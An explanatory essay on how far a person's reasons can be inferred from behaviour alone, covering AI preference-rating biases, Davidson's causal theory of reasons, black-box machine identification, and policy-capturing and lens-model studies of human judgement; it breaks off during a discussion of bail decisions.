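# What a Capable AI Could Learn About a Person's Reasons from Behaviour Alone

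## What it means to recover someone's reasons

Inferring a person's reasons from behaviour means working backwards from what they did to what led them to do it. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have long worked on this problem. AI researchers joined them in the late 1990s because they wanted machines that could learn what people value by watching them choose. The same response can have many possible causes, and the person who gave it may not know which ones produced it. An observer with unlimited computing power could ask a great many questions and draw every conclusion the responses support, but still might not be able to recover all of the person's reasons.

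A small example raises most of the difficulties in recovering someone's reasons. A company that builds a language model (a program that writes text) pays a woman to compare the model's answers. She reads a medical question, such as whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood-pressure drug, and then two answers. The second answer is longer and includes a warning to see a doctor before combining the drugs. She picks it, but her choice alone doesn't show whether she did so for its length, its warning, its position or some other reason.

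- The warning matters to her. She thinks medical advice of this kind ought to carry one.
- The length impressed her. A long answer looks thorough, and she would have picked this one with the warning deleted.
- She thinks the shorter answer is false, in which case her choice reflects a belief about drugs and says little about her taste in answers.
- She tends to pick whichever option comes second.

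Several of these can be true at once, and her click looks the same in every case.

None of the four is far-fetched. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices between AI answers to clinical questions, made by at least 736 clinicians. The answers they chose were systematically longer. For 5,168 of the choices, the paper could also test what predicted the clinician's choice, using a measure of fit (McFadden's pseudo-R²) on which 0 means no help at all and values near 1 mean almost perfect prediction. The fit was 0.551 using the clinicians' scores for accuracy and harmlessness, and 0.588 using length together with their scores for clarity and completeness. It was 0.0002 using whether an answer refused the question or escalated the case, which was the nearest thing in the analysis to a warning.

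These results do not establish that the clinicians gave caution no weight or that they gave polish a great deal. Refusals and escalations appeared in well under a tenth of the answers, and a rare feature cannot account for many votes even if it decides every vote where it appears. All the features together reached only 0.731, far short of the sum of the two large figures, so safety and polish must largely carry the same information about the vote. The same clinician scored the answers and voted, so a general liking for one answer could have raised all its scores at once. Elhassan and colleagues present the analysis as a probe of possible mechanisms and say that it does not identify causes.

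People's preference for longer answers is just as clear outside medicine. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed 29,347 ratings, from 1 to 100, that 1,396 people gave to answers from 21 models. Among answers to the same prompt, with the other measured features held equal, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. The difference for caution phrases was 0.05 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. People also tended to perceive longer answers as more factual and informative, so "she likes length" and "she thinks the longer answer is more accurate" may be compatible explanations. Length could be a cue, meaning a feature of the case on which her judgement depends, and that cue could lead her to believe the answer is more accurate.

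Adding more raters would not settle the matter. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected practising lawyers' comparisons of AI-written legal work for *JudgmentBench*, and they point out that raters can agree with one another while responding to surface cues only loosely related to quality. If the better document in every pair were also the longer one, a lawyer who judged quality perfectly and a lawyer who always chose the longer document would make the same choices.

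*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reported that raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), shows only a slight lean. The 2024 paper suggested that the response people read last may make a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have happened to write more of the second responses. The percentages are consistent with both explanations, so they don't show whether the raters were biased or judging well.

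### Having a reason and acting on it

Suppose someone asks the rater why she chose the answer, and she mentions the warning. The warning makes the answer safer, so it is a *justification*, meaning a consideration that supports her choice whether or not it influenced her. A *causal reason* is a consideration that actually led her to the choice, whether or not she knows it. The warning could be both, or it could be only a justification if she chose the answer entirely because of its length.

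The modern form of the distinction comes from "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), an essay by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who later reprinted it in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On his account, giving someone's reason for an action means identifying a pair of attitudes, a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The rater, for example, wants to reward careful answers and believes the second answer is careful. Davidson observed that a person can have such a pair and perform the action, yet not have acted *because* of it. He argued that causation is what separates "she clicked because she wanted to reward care" from "she clicked, and she wanted to reward care".

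Many philosophers of the time thought instead that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern. For example, we understand why a driver raises his arm once we see that he is approaching a turn and that drivers signal at turns. Davidson replied that the driver could fit this pattern and still be raising his arm for some other reason. From the pattern we can tell that he had a reason to signal, but not whether he acted on it.

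*Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, describes Davidson's causal view as dominant and often regarded as obvious. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, accepts the view but thinks the consensus rests on a faulty argument, since opponents of the causal view have found other ways to account for the "because". He argues instead that people often do what they have reason to do, which would be a staggering coincidence if their reasons did not cause their actions. An observer of the rater mostly doesn't need to settle this dispute. The observer wants to distinguish the reason the rater acted on from one that was merely available, and opponents who have met Davidson's challenge can also account for that difference.

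Causation alone is not quite enough, though. Speaks (2004), in lecture notes on Davidson's essay, repeats a case that Davidson later devised. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want and his belief caused the loosening, but he did not let go for that reason, or for any reason. Similarly, a rater could be so anxious to reward the careful answer that her finger slips onto it. The reason has to cause the action in the right way, and that way is hard to specify.

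The habit of picking the second option is a simpler case. Being listed second doesn't count in favour of an answer, so the habit causes her choice but is not a reason for it. An observer who wants to know her reasons still has to find such causes, if only to separate their effects from those of her reasons.

Nor can the observer assume that she has done the subtracting herself. Davidson held that people usually know their own reasons without needing any evidence, but that they can get them wrong, particularly when they have two reasons and only one of them is pleasing. His example is a poisoner who wants to save Charles pain and also wants Charles out of the way. The rater's situation is milder, but the warning is clearly the more flattering of her possible reasons. (How often people go wrong about this is an empirical matter, on which psychologists have a good deal of evidence.)

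### Predicting, explaining, labelling

"Recovering her reasons" can mean at least three different achievements, and they get harder in the order given here.

The observer might want to predict her answers. To predict all of them, it would need to know her *policy*, the map from every question or situation to what she would answer or do. A record of her past ratings is only part of that map. Engineers say they have *black-box* access to a machine when they can choose its inputs and see its outputs but cannot look inside. With full black-box access to the rater, the observer could show her any pair of answers and see which she picks. In principle, that would be enough to fill in the whole policy.

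A policy doesn't specify how she gets from the question to the click. She might keep a running favourite as she reads, or she might score each answer separately and compare the scores. If both procedures yield the same choice for every possible pair, an observer can't tell them apart from her choices alone. Finding the process she actually uses is therefore a further goal, and it requires *white-box* access, the ability to observe the internal mechanism. Having this access is like being able to step through a program line by line, but with every variable and function name replaced by a random string.

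Those missing names are the last and hardest thing to recover. The observer might trace the rater's whole mechanism and find a component that raises an answer's score as the word count goes up. That component could be a value (she likes thorough answers), a belief (she thinks long answers are more often correct) or a mistake (she would disown it if someone pointed it out). The mechanism is the same under all three labels, but an AI system should respond differently to each. If she values thoroughness for its own sake, it should write at length. If she merely believes that long answers are more accurate, it should give her accurate answers and perhaps correct the belief. If the component is a mistake, it should ignore length. Knowing both the mechanism and the right labels is *labelled access*, which some alignment researchers call structured white-box knowledge.

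People label one another's mental states all the time and rarely notice. When a speaker freezes on stage, the audience sees fear without inspecting the speaker's brain, because they share assumptions about how human minds work. An observer without those assumptions would have to get the labels from somewhere else.

There may also be no single part of the mechanism to label "value". *Who's On First?* (Dennett, 2003) treats beliefs as abstractions that describe a person's complex overall state, much as horsepower describes an engine without being one of its parts. If preferences are like that, it is a mistake to look for a preference component, and labelling means finding the best summary of the whole mechanism.

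Success at one of these goals does not guarantee success at another. In the same essay, Davidson claims that everyday generalisations about reasons and actions can never be sharpened into laws that predict reliably. The laws that do govern a person's movements might use only the vocabulary of neurology, chemistry or physics, so a perfect predictor of the rater might contain nothing that anyone would recognise as a reason. Conversely, a person can know the cause of an event without being able to predict similar events. Someone who sees a rock go through a window knows what broke it, even if they cannot predict which blows will break which windows.

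### Asking her why

So far the observer has only watched her choose, but can also ask her why. "Behaviour" here means everything an outside observer can record about a person, including what she says about herself. Her saying "I picked it for the warning" is an event with a cause, just as her click is.

Dennett developed a way to treat such statements as data when studying conscious experience. The investigator records the sounds a person makes, interprets them as assertions, and compiles a list of what she believes about her own mind, without assuming that the beliefs are true. Dennett admits that this can be a little creepy. If someone runs into his laboratory shouting that the building is on fire, he writes down that the subject believes the building is on fire. Applying the method to the rater stretches it from experiences to reasons, but it gives the observer a new fact, that she believes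 the warning influenced her. The observer then has to explain that belief as well as her choice. She may believe it because it is true, or because a warning is the kind of thing that ought to influence a person in her job.

Other philosophers consider this too detached. David Chalmers, whom Dennett quotes at length, would accept a person's report as a guide to her experience unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. But he concedes that the two attitudes permit exactly the same experiments and differ only over how to interpret the results. An observer who starts out trusting the rater can therefore record the same evidence as one who starts out neutral. Since that evidence includes her account of herself, "behaviour alone" covers much more than what an observer could learn by watching her in silence.

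### Why alignment researchers care

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people want. It soon runs into the rater's predicament, because nobody can write down everything people want. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that people cannot necessarily put their values into words. He therefore proposes machines that start out uncertain about human preferences and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them.

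Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, start from a similar premise. People may have sound intuitions about what is better or worse but be unable to state the rules behind them or reliably report the reasoning that produced them. They may still be able to judge particular cases. Irving and Askell therefore propose asking people a very large number of questions about which actions or outcomes are better, and training a system on the answers until it can reproduce their judgements. The system would then have the same fuzzy grasp of the rules as the people it learned from, without anyone having to spell them out. Ratings like the one in the example are now standard in training language models.

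In the terms used above, this is a plan to learn the policy without addressing the reasons directly. Irving and Askell saw that this would not be enough. A judgement that something is "better" mixes facts with values, and they expected quick, direct answers to reflect people's biases too. They roughly define human values as "whatever it is that causes people to choose one option over another", suitably corrected by reflection. The causal part of this definition includes every influence on a choice. If an option's being second influenced the rater, then its position is one of the causes of her choice. The correction has to exclude that influence, but somebody must first decide that her leaning towards the second option was a mistake and her wish for a warning was not.

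## What questioning a closed system can establish

An observer must discover the rater's leaning towards the second option before correcting for it. For now, the observer can only ask her things and record what she does. In this way she resembles a sealed box with buttons on the outside and a lamp that goes on or off. Since the 1950s mathematicians have worked out what an experimenter can learn about simple boxes of this kind, and some of the limits they found hold however clever the experimenter is.

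### A box with one button

In "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956), the American mathematician Edward Moore described machines with a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine from its current state to the next, and the state determines the output. The experimenter can choose inputs and observe outputs but cannot see the machine's internal state.

A box has one button and one lamp. The lamp starts on, goes off at the first press, stays off at the second and comes back on at the third, and then the cycle repeats. A ring of three states would produce this pattern, and so would a ring of six whose second half repeated the outputs of its first. Boxes built in these two ways would light their lamps at the same presses, so no sequence of presses could distinguish them. Such machines are equivalent, and Moore showed that experiments can identify a machine only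 up to equivalence. At best, the experimenter ends up with the smallest machine that behaves the same way.

Questioning a closed system can't fully identify it without some outside information. Moore proved that for any machine and any experiment of fixed length, there is a different machine that would give the same outputs, although some other experiment would tell the two apart. The second machine can be a copy of the first with a counter that changes its output just after the experiment ends. An experiment of 1,000 button presses misses a difference that appears at press 1,001. In the same way, a thousand consistent comparisons by the rater don't logically guarantee anything about the next one.

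The experimenter can rule out the misbehaving copy by knowing in advance a low enough limit on the machine's number of states, because the copy needs extra states to count with. Moore showed that if the states of an n-state machine all differ in behaviour, then for any two of them, some sequence of at most n − 1 inputs will reveal the difference. And if the experimenter can get from any state to any other, a long enough experiment will identify the machine, up to equivalence, among all machines with the same number of states.

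People don't meet that last condition, since a rater can't go back to never having seen a question. Moore described an extreme case, a machine whose states all differ in behaviour, but where no single experiment can reveal which state it started in because every possible first input destroys some of the evidence. He compared this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Survey researchers face a milder version of the problem whenever an early question affects the answer to a later one.

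### Learning the box by asking

When conditions are good, though, questioning can be very efficient. The computer scientist Dana Angluin showed this in "Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples" (1987) with an algorithm called L*, which uses two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner asks for the machine's output after a particular sequence of inputs from the starting state. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete model of the machine and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, a "teacher" who knows the machine supplies a sequence on which the model fails.

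On the lamp box, L* runs as follows.

1. The learner asks about zero presses (on) and one press (off). The outputs differ, so these histories must lead to different states.
2. It asks about two presses (off). That matches one press, so the learner provisionally treats the two histories as leading to the same state. Its model is now a lamp that goes off at the first press and stays off forever.
3. It proposes this model. The teacher rejects it and offers three presses as a counterexample, because the real lamp is on by then.
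4. The learner had merged "one press" with "two presses", but a further press leaves the lamp off in one case and turns it on in the other. It therefore splits them, and starts recording what the lamp does after one more press.

| Presses so far | Lamp now | Lamp after one more press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | off |
| 1 | off | off |
| 2 | off | on |
| 3 | on | off |
| 4 | off | off |

The table has three different patterns, so the learner's model needs three states. Three presses give the same pattern as zero, and four give the same pattern as one, so the states form a ring. The learner proposes this ring and the teacher accepts it, after six readings of the lamp and two proposals.

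L* sorts histories into classes rather than looking for parts inside the box. Fisman, in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*, explains that such methods typically rely on a correspondence between the machine's states and these classes, where two histories belong to the same class if nothing that follows could distinguish them. Even if the box held six states, L* would still return three. According to _L* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata_ (2016), its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the smallest matching machine, far more slowly than the time needed to try every possible sequence.

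The rater could not serve as the teacher, because nobody could expect her to take a complete model of herself and find the one situation where it goes wrong. An observer would have to try situations and look for failures. Angluin considered a similar substitute, in which random tests replace the equivalence queries. The result is weaker, since the learner gets a model that is probably right about most situations of the kind it sampled.

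### The combination lock

A different box shows how much weaker. It has ten buttons, numbered 0 to 9, and its lamp lights only after one particular sequence of n digits. The mechanism needs little more than one state per digit of the sequence. But each wrong sequence leaves the lamp dark and rules out only itself, so in the worst case the experimenter needs 10^n tries. At one try per second, that could take about eleven and a half days for six digits and about 32,000 years for twelve.

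More computing power doesn't help here, because a million attempts that leave the lamp dark reveal almost nothing about the combination. Angluin (1988) showed more generally, in *Queries and Concept Learning*, that if each answer may eliminate only one candidate, the number of questions has to grow with the number of candidates. L* avoids this only because its teacher answers a wrong hypothesis with a counterexample. The learner would propose that the lamp never lights, and any counterexample would have to contain the combination.

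An observer who tested random combinations would almost certainly conclude that the lamp never lights. That model is wrong about one six-digit combination in a million, and it predicts ordinary button presses very well. Whether it is good enough depends on what the observer wants to know. A large bribe, for example, is a rare input, and the rater's record on medical questions may not show how she would respond to one.

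Unlike locks, people tend to respond similarly to similar situations, so the observer can use an answer about one drug to help predict the answer about the next. But this inference relies on prior knowledge about people, which Moore's theorem doesn't provide.

### Different insides, same answers

The six-state ring is a rather dull example of equivalence because its extra states don't affect its behaviour. Psychologists met a more interesting case in the 1970s while arguing about mental images. Some held that the mind stores an imagined scene in a format like a picture, and others that it stores a set of propositions, which are abstract statements that are true or false. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could never settle the question, because a theory about a format makes no predictions until someone adds the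 processes that operate on that format.

His argument is short enough to give in full. Suppose that the true theory has an encoding process E, which turns a stimulus S into an internal representation, a process T, which transforms that representation, and a decoding process D, which turns the result into a response. The response is then D(T(E(S))). Now take a rival format, and let f translate every representation into it, one for one, so that f⁻¹ translates back. Give the rival these processes:

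- E′(S) = f(E(S))
- T′(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x)))
- D′(x) = D(f⁻¹(x))

The rival encodes the stimulus as f(E(S)) and transforms this into f(T(E(S))). Decoding cancels the translation f and gives D(T(E(S))), the same response as the original theory, for every stimulus. Each step in one theory also matches a step in the other, so the rival can reproduce reaction times if its steps take equally long. Because the rival's steps may include some translating, Anderson had to assume that it can do its internal work faster.

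He applied this to an experiment by Cooper and Shepard, who showed people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or mirror-reversed. On the picture theory, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty cells, turns it a little at a time until the letter is upright, and compares the result with a stored grid. On the rival propositional theory, the mind holds a list of the letter's lines and their angles, and changes the angles a little at a time. Both processes take more steps for a bigger tilt.

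Anderson's mimicry result applies only to rival formats that preserve every distinction the original format makes. A format that discarded the difference between an R and its mirror image would give wrong answers, and behaviour would refute it.

In *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), Hayes-Roth replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. He listed five fallacies, among them the assumption that an invertible function links the states of competing theories, and argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. Anderson answered both him and another critic, the Canadian cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Pylyshyn held that the main evidence for choosing between computational theories with the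 same outputs is "relative complexity evidence", such as response times, which bears on the steps between input and output. The critics have a point about the assumption of speed. If independent evidence fixed how long each basic mental operation takes, a rival theory would have to account for the time its translations take. But Anderson's claim was about what behaviour can establish without that extra constraint.

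Anderson thought three things might help decide between the theories. Physiology could do so in principle, but he knew of no observation of the brain that came close to showing a picture or a proposition. Parsimony favours a single abstract format, because one set of laws would then cover both words and images. Efficiency instead favours separate formats for visual, verbal and abstract material, since well-designed computer systems have special formats for the kinds of data they handle often. He concluded that parsimony and efficiency might reveal how many formats the mind uses, but probably not what they are like.

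He wasn't very troubled by this. Refuting one model refutes all its equivalents, and no model at the time accounted for the existing data, so he advised psychologists to build one that did. That is sensible advice for predicting behaviour but less reassuring for anyone who wants the rater's reasons, particularly as a theorem from alignment research shows that values and mistakes can be traded against each other in a similar way.

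### A table in place of a mind

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gives an extreme example of equivalent behaviour. He imagines programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible, writing those replies as his Aunt Bertha might. A machine then searches the list for conversations that begin with whatever the questioner has typed so far, picks one, and types its next line. It could respond sensibly to any questioning for an hour, but Block judges that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

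Block argued against the idea that intelligence is only a capacity to respond sensibly. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that his machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process. Reasons are a harder case for that reply than intelligence. Suppose the programmers use a perfect psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to fill the machine's list with exactly what she would say. She may recommend a doctor because she is worried, but the machine types the same words because they come next on the list, and no worry takes place while it runs.

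An obvious objection to the table is its size. Block considers an estimate of 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences. With a hundred of them in an hour, that makes 10^1500 conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that his argument needs the machine only to be logically possible, which seems right for his purposes. An observer of a real rater, however, can use the objection. Her brain has something like 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and no known way of storing information would fit 10^1500 conversations into them. The observer can therefore rule out the table without opening her skull, but this relies on knowledge of anatomy rather than on anything she typed. The cap on Moore's machines worked in the same way.

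### How much a lifetime of answers could contain

Even when hypotheses are not truly equivalent, a person's answers can distinguish only a limited number of them. A yes/no answer has two possible values, so it carries at most one *bit* of information. Ten such answers can separate at most 2^10 = 1,024 hypotheses, and twenty can separate at most about a million. The questions add no information about the person because the observer wrote them.

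*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second. For example, a fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. At that rate, a person's behaviour over fifty years of sixteen-hour waking days, or about 10^9 seconds, conveys roughly 10^10 bits, a little over a gigabyte.

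The brain's capacity looks much larger than the amount of information in fifty years of behaviour. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate in fibroblasts* gives an upper bound of 5 × 10^14 bits, based on 10^14 synapses at about 5 bits each. Fifty years of behaviour would supply one bit for every 10,000 synapses, or about 1/50,000 of the upper bound.

The 10-bit figure is open to dispute. For speech, *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites estimates of about 39 bits per second at the level of sounds and 13 at the level of words. Even 39 would leave the total more than 10,000 times too small. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a more serious objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the limit holds for deliberate thought but leaves out the unconscious control of movement,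 which they say carries most of a person's information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) also stresses that the rate counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist hits, and not slight variations in how the typist hits it.

Cameras could capture many of those variations. But to match the synapse figure within fifty years, a recording would have to yield nearly half a million informative bits every second, and much of that information would presumably concern balance and muscle control. This budget is a reason to doubt that an AI could reconstruct a brain, connection by connection, from deliberate behaviour and no other knowledge. It does not show that the rater's reasons are out of reach, because learning why she likes long answers does not require knowing the strength of every synapse.

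Other knowledge makes a very large difference. Go back to the 1,024 hypotheses, and suppose the observer already gives one of them a probability of one half. It asks about that one first. Half the time it is finished after a single question, and otherwise it needs about ten more, so the average falls from ten questions to six. For a four-digit lock, a good guess that the owner used a date cuts 10,000 combinations to 366. With people, the savings can be far greater. If the rater mentions that she trained as a pharmacist, one short answer changes what the observer should expect on hundreds of questions about drugs. Almost all of that information came from other pharmacists. (If the lock's owner picked the digits at random, the guess about dates will probably waste 366 tries.)

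A more intelligent observer would have better starting assumptions of this kind and ask better questions. If 99% of the hypotheses, weighted by probability, predict that she will say yes, her answer yields only 0.08 bits on average. A question that splits them evenly yields one bit. With the ibuprofen answers, the observer could pair a short answer that includes a warning with a long answer that doesn't, then swap their order. A few dozen such pairs might reveal more than thousands in which the longer answer always has the warning.

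Neither advantage helps if two hypotheses predict the same responses to every question. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after some evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other. If the predictions are identical, that ratio is always 1, so the odds never change. Suppose the rater would make the same choices whether she kept a running favourite or scored each answer separately. An observer that starts out thinking the running favourite three times as likely will still think so after watching her choose for fifty years.

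## Fitting a model to a person's judgements

The rater's choices can't show whether she keeps a running favourite or scores each answer separately. They can show how much an extra hundred words, or a warning, tends to raise her opinion of an answer. Psychologists have estimated such effects since the 1950s with a method called *policy capturing*. An investigator describes each case by a few cues, expressed as numbers, then shows a person many cases and records a numerical judgement of each one. A computer finds the weights that bring this formula as close as possible to the judgements:

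y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here y is the judgement and each x is the value of one cue. Each weight w is the change in the judgement when that cue goes up by one unit and the others stay the same. The usual technique, linear regression, chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors. It doesn't require asking the person what her weights are. Researchers in this tradition call the weights her "policy", but this report uses "weights" because "policy" can also mean the full map from situations to responses, which covers much more.

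### Cues that move together

Suppose the rater now gives each of three answers a score. Let x₁ be an answer's length in hundreds of words and x₂ the number of warnings in it.

| Length (x₁) | Warnings (x₂) | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 |

The two cues always have the same value, so the scores determine only the sum of the weights, w₁ + w₂ = 10. Weights of 10 and 0, 0 and 10, 5 and 5, and 15 and −5 all fit perfectly, though the last pair would mean that warnings annoy her. Even ten thousand more answers of this sort would not rule out any of the four.

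One answer of a different kind is enough to separate the four sets of weights. The investigator writes an answer of 300 words with no warnings, for which the four sets predict scores of 30, 0, 15 and 45. She gives it 24, so 3w₁ = 24, and therefore w₁ is 8 and w₂ is 2.

In real material, cues usually overlap without matching exactly. The data then determine the weights, but small slips in scoring can change them a lot. Suppose the fourth answer had 300 words and two warnings. With weights of 8 and 2 she should give it 28, but she is in a good mood and gives it 30. The best-fitting weights are now 10 and 0, so warnings no longer affect the predicted score. The same two-point slip on the answer without warnings would have moved w₁ only from 8 to about 8.7.

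Good predictions don't guarantee good weights either. If both cues are on a common scale and their correlation is 0.5, a model with weights of 5 and 5 makes predictions that correlate at 0.94 with those of a model with weights of 8 and 2. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together along a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.) An investigator who checked only the predictions might accept the wrong model.

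Designed cases solve this problem but are less realistic. A rater who spends a morning on long answers with the warnings removed may not judge them as she would ordinary ones. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, reviewed five decades of studies and found that 62% of the laboratory studies used cues with no overlap, while none of the field studies did. They also note that when one cue can substitute for another, people may rely on different cues on different occasions, which a single set of weights can't represent.

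### When the model beats the judge

Often there is also a correct answer, such as a patient's actual diagnosis. The psychologist Egon Brunswik treated both the truth and the person's judgement as functions of the same cues, which act like a lens between them. Investigators can therefore fit two formulas, one to the truth and one to the judgements, and compare them using the *lens model equation*:

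rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ, or *achievement*, is the correlation between the judgements and the truth.
- G, or *matching*, is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high when the person weights the cues as the world does.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the truth and its own formula, and measures how predictable the world is from these cues.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judgements and their formula, and measures how consistently the person applies the weights.
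- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero if, for example, the person makes good use of a cue that the investigator left out, or combines cues in a way that a weighted sum misses.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used this equation to study 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients on how likely they were to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on their scores on the 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* recounts that the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, had already reviewed evidence that formulas fitted to actual outcomes predict better than clinicians. Goldberg instead fitted a formula to each clinician's own ratings, without using the true diagnoses.

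The typical clinician's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the true diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical model fitted to one clinician's ratings.

The lens model equation explains how. For the typical clinician, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The first term comes to about 0.24 and the second to about 0.05. Together they match the clinician's 0.28, apart from rounding. A formula applies its weights the same way every time, so Rₛ is 1 for the model. The second term disappears and the first rises to 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The model loses the 0.05 that came from the clinician doing more than adding up weighted cues, but gains 0.07 because boredom, tiredness and distraction don't make it inconsistent.

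Averaging all 29 clinicians' ratings of a patient should cancel out many of their individual slips. The averaged ratings correlated with the truth at 0.35, slightly better than the 0.33 of a model fitted to them. This supports the explanation above, since the model had no advantage when there was less inconsistency to remove. The models still outperformed individual clinicians when Goldberg built them on a small set of cases and tested them on new ones. In one of his seven groups of patients, however, the typical clinician did clearly better than the model, by 0.20 to 0.13.

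Karelaia and Hogarth found the same pattern more widely, in a working paper covering 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgements. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks. In the working paper, people's average achievement was 0.55, and the estimate for models of those people was 0.64. That estimate is G × Rₑ, and Karelaia and Hogarth warn that only a test on new cases can establish how accurate such models are. According to *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, earlier reviews failed to correct properly for measurement error and other artefacts, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

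The clinicians' ratings partly reflected slips that had nothing to do with the patient. Leaving out these slips makes a model's diagnoses more accurate, but it also makes the model a less complete account of why a clinician gave a particular rating. The model may also leave out something the person was right to use. C averaged 0.13 when judges had to pick out the cues themselves and 0.03 when they received the cues as numbers. Karelaia and Hogarth interpret the difference as a sign that the judges who picked out their own cues were using information missing from the investigators' formulas.

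### A formula is not a procedure

Even a formula that includes every cue and predicts all of a person's judgements may not describe how the person reached those judgements. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, called such models *paramorphic*, a term from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures, as calcite and aragonite do.

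Suppose two raters, Ann and Beth, compare answers by whether they have a warning, cite a source and are polite. Ann gives 4 points for a warning, 2 for a source and 1 for politeness, and picks the answer with the higher total. Beth checks for warnings first. If only one answer has a warning, she picks it. Otherwise she checks sources in the same way, and then politeness. They will agree on every pair of answers that differ in any of these features, because 4 is more than 2 + 1 and 2 is more than 1.

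Given a choice between an answer with only a warning and a polite, sourced answer without one, both chose the warning. Ann considered the source and the politeness, but the warning outweighed them, 4 points to 3. Beth decided before considering either. Only Ann chose the answer *in spite of* the other one's politeness. A regression with weights of 4, 2 and 1 could fit either woman's choices perfectly, so the fit would not reveal this difference.

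Goldberg thought there was little controversy about the power of such models to predict clinicians' judgements, but wrote that researchers had used them "probably somewhat inappropriately" to explain how clinicians combine cues. If the investigator varied the cues independently, the weights still show which cues affected a clinician's judgements and roughly how much.

### Finding a cue that nobody listed

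Policy capturing can weigh only the cues that somebody thought to measure. If the rater responds to an unmeasured cue, its influence will end up in the error term or in the weight of a measured cue that tends to accompany it. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) develops a way to search for such cues and tries it on judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina.

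Within a day or two of an arrest, a judge there decides whether the defendant will await trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained one algorithm on the charge, the prior record and the defendant's age and sex, and another on only the pixels of the mug shot. They used 22,696 arrests for training and 9,604 for testing, and left another 19,009 untouched until a journal had accepted the paper. The main findings also held for those arrests.

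Accuracy here is the probability that a randomly chosen detained defendant gets a higher predicted chance of detention than a randomly chosen released one. Guessing would score 0.5. The two algorithms combined scored 0.780, and the mug-shot algorithm alone scored 0.625. The face therefore accounted for 0.125 of the 0.280 improvement over guessing, or 45%. Measured by R², the share of variation explained, the face accounted for 0.03 out of 0.11, or 27%.

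The paper's headline claim is therefore that the face accounts for up to half of the *predictable* variation in whom judges jail. Most of the variation was not predictable from these data, and an R² of 0.03 means that the face accounted for about 3% of all the variation in the decisions. The two sources also overlap, since a photograph usually reveals a defendant's sex and something about his age.

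Still, a figure of 3% is compatible with large differences between groups. Judges detained 23.3% of defendants overall, and the quarter with the highest face-based predictions were detained 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The gap in detention rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points. The algorithm's predictions also reflected more than familiar prejudices. Only 22% of the variation in them was explained by the combination of sex, age, race, skin tone, four impressions that psychologists had already studied (attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness) and ordinary people's guesses about whom a judge would detain.

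Ludwig and Mullainathan now had a good predictor but did not know what its predictions were based on. As they put it, they had replaced one black box, the judge's mind, with another. Looking at the algorithm's weights would not help, because no one can interpret a weight on a single pixel. Comparing real faces would not help much either, because any two differ in many irrelevant ways.

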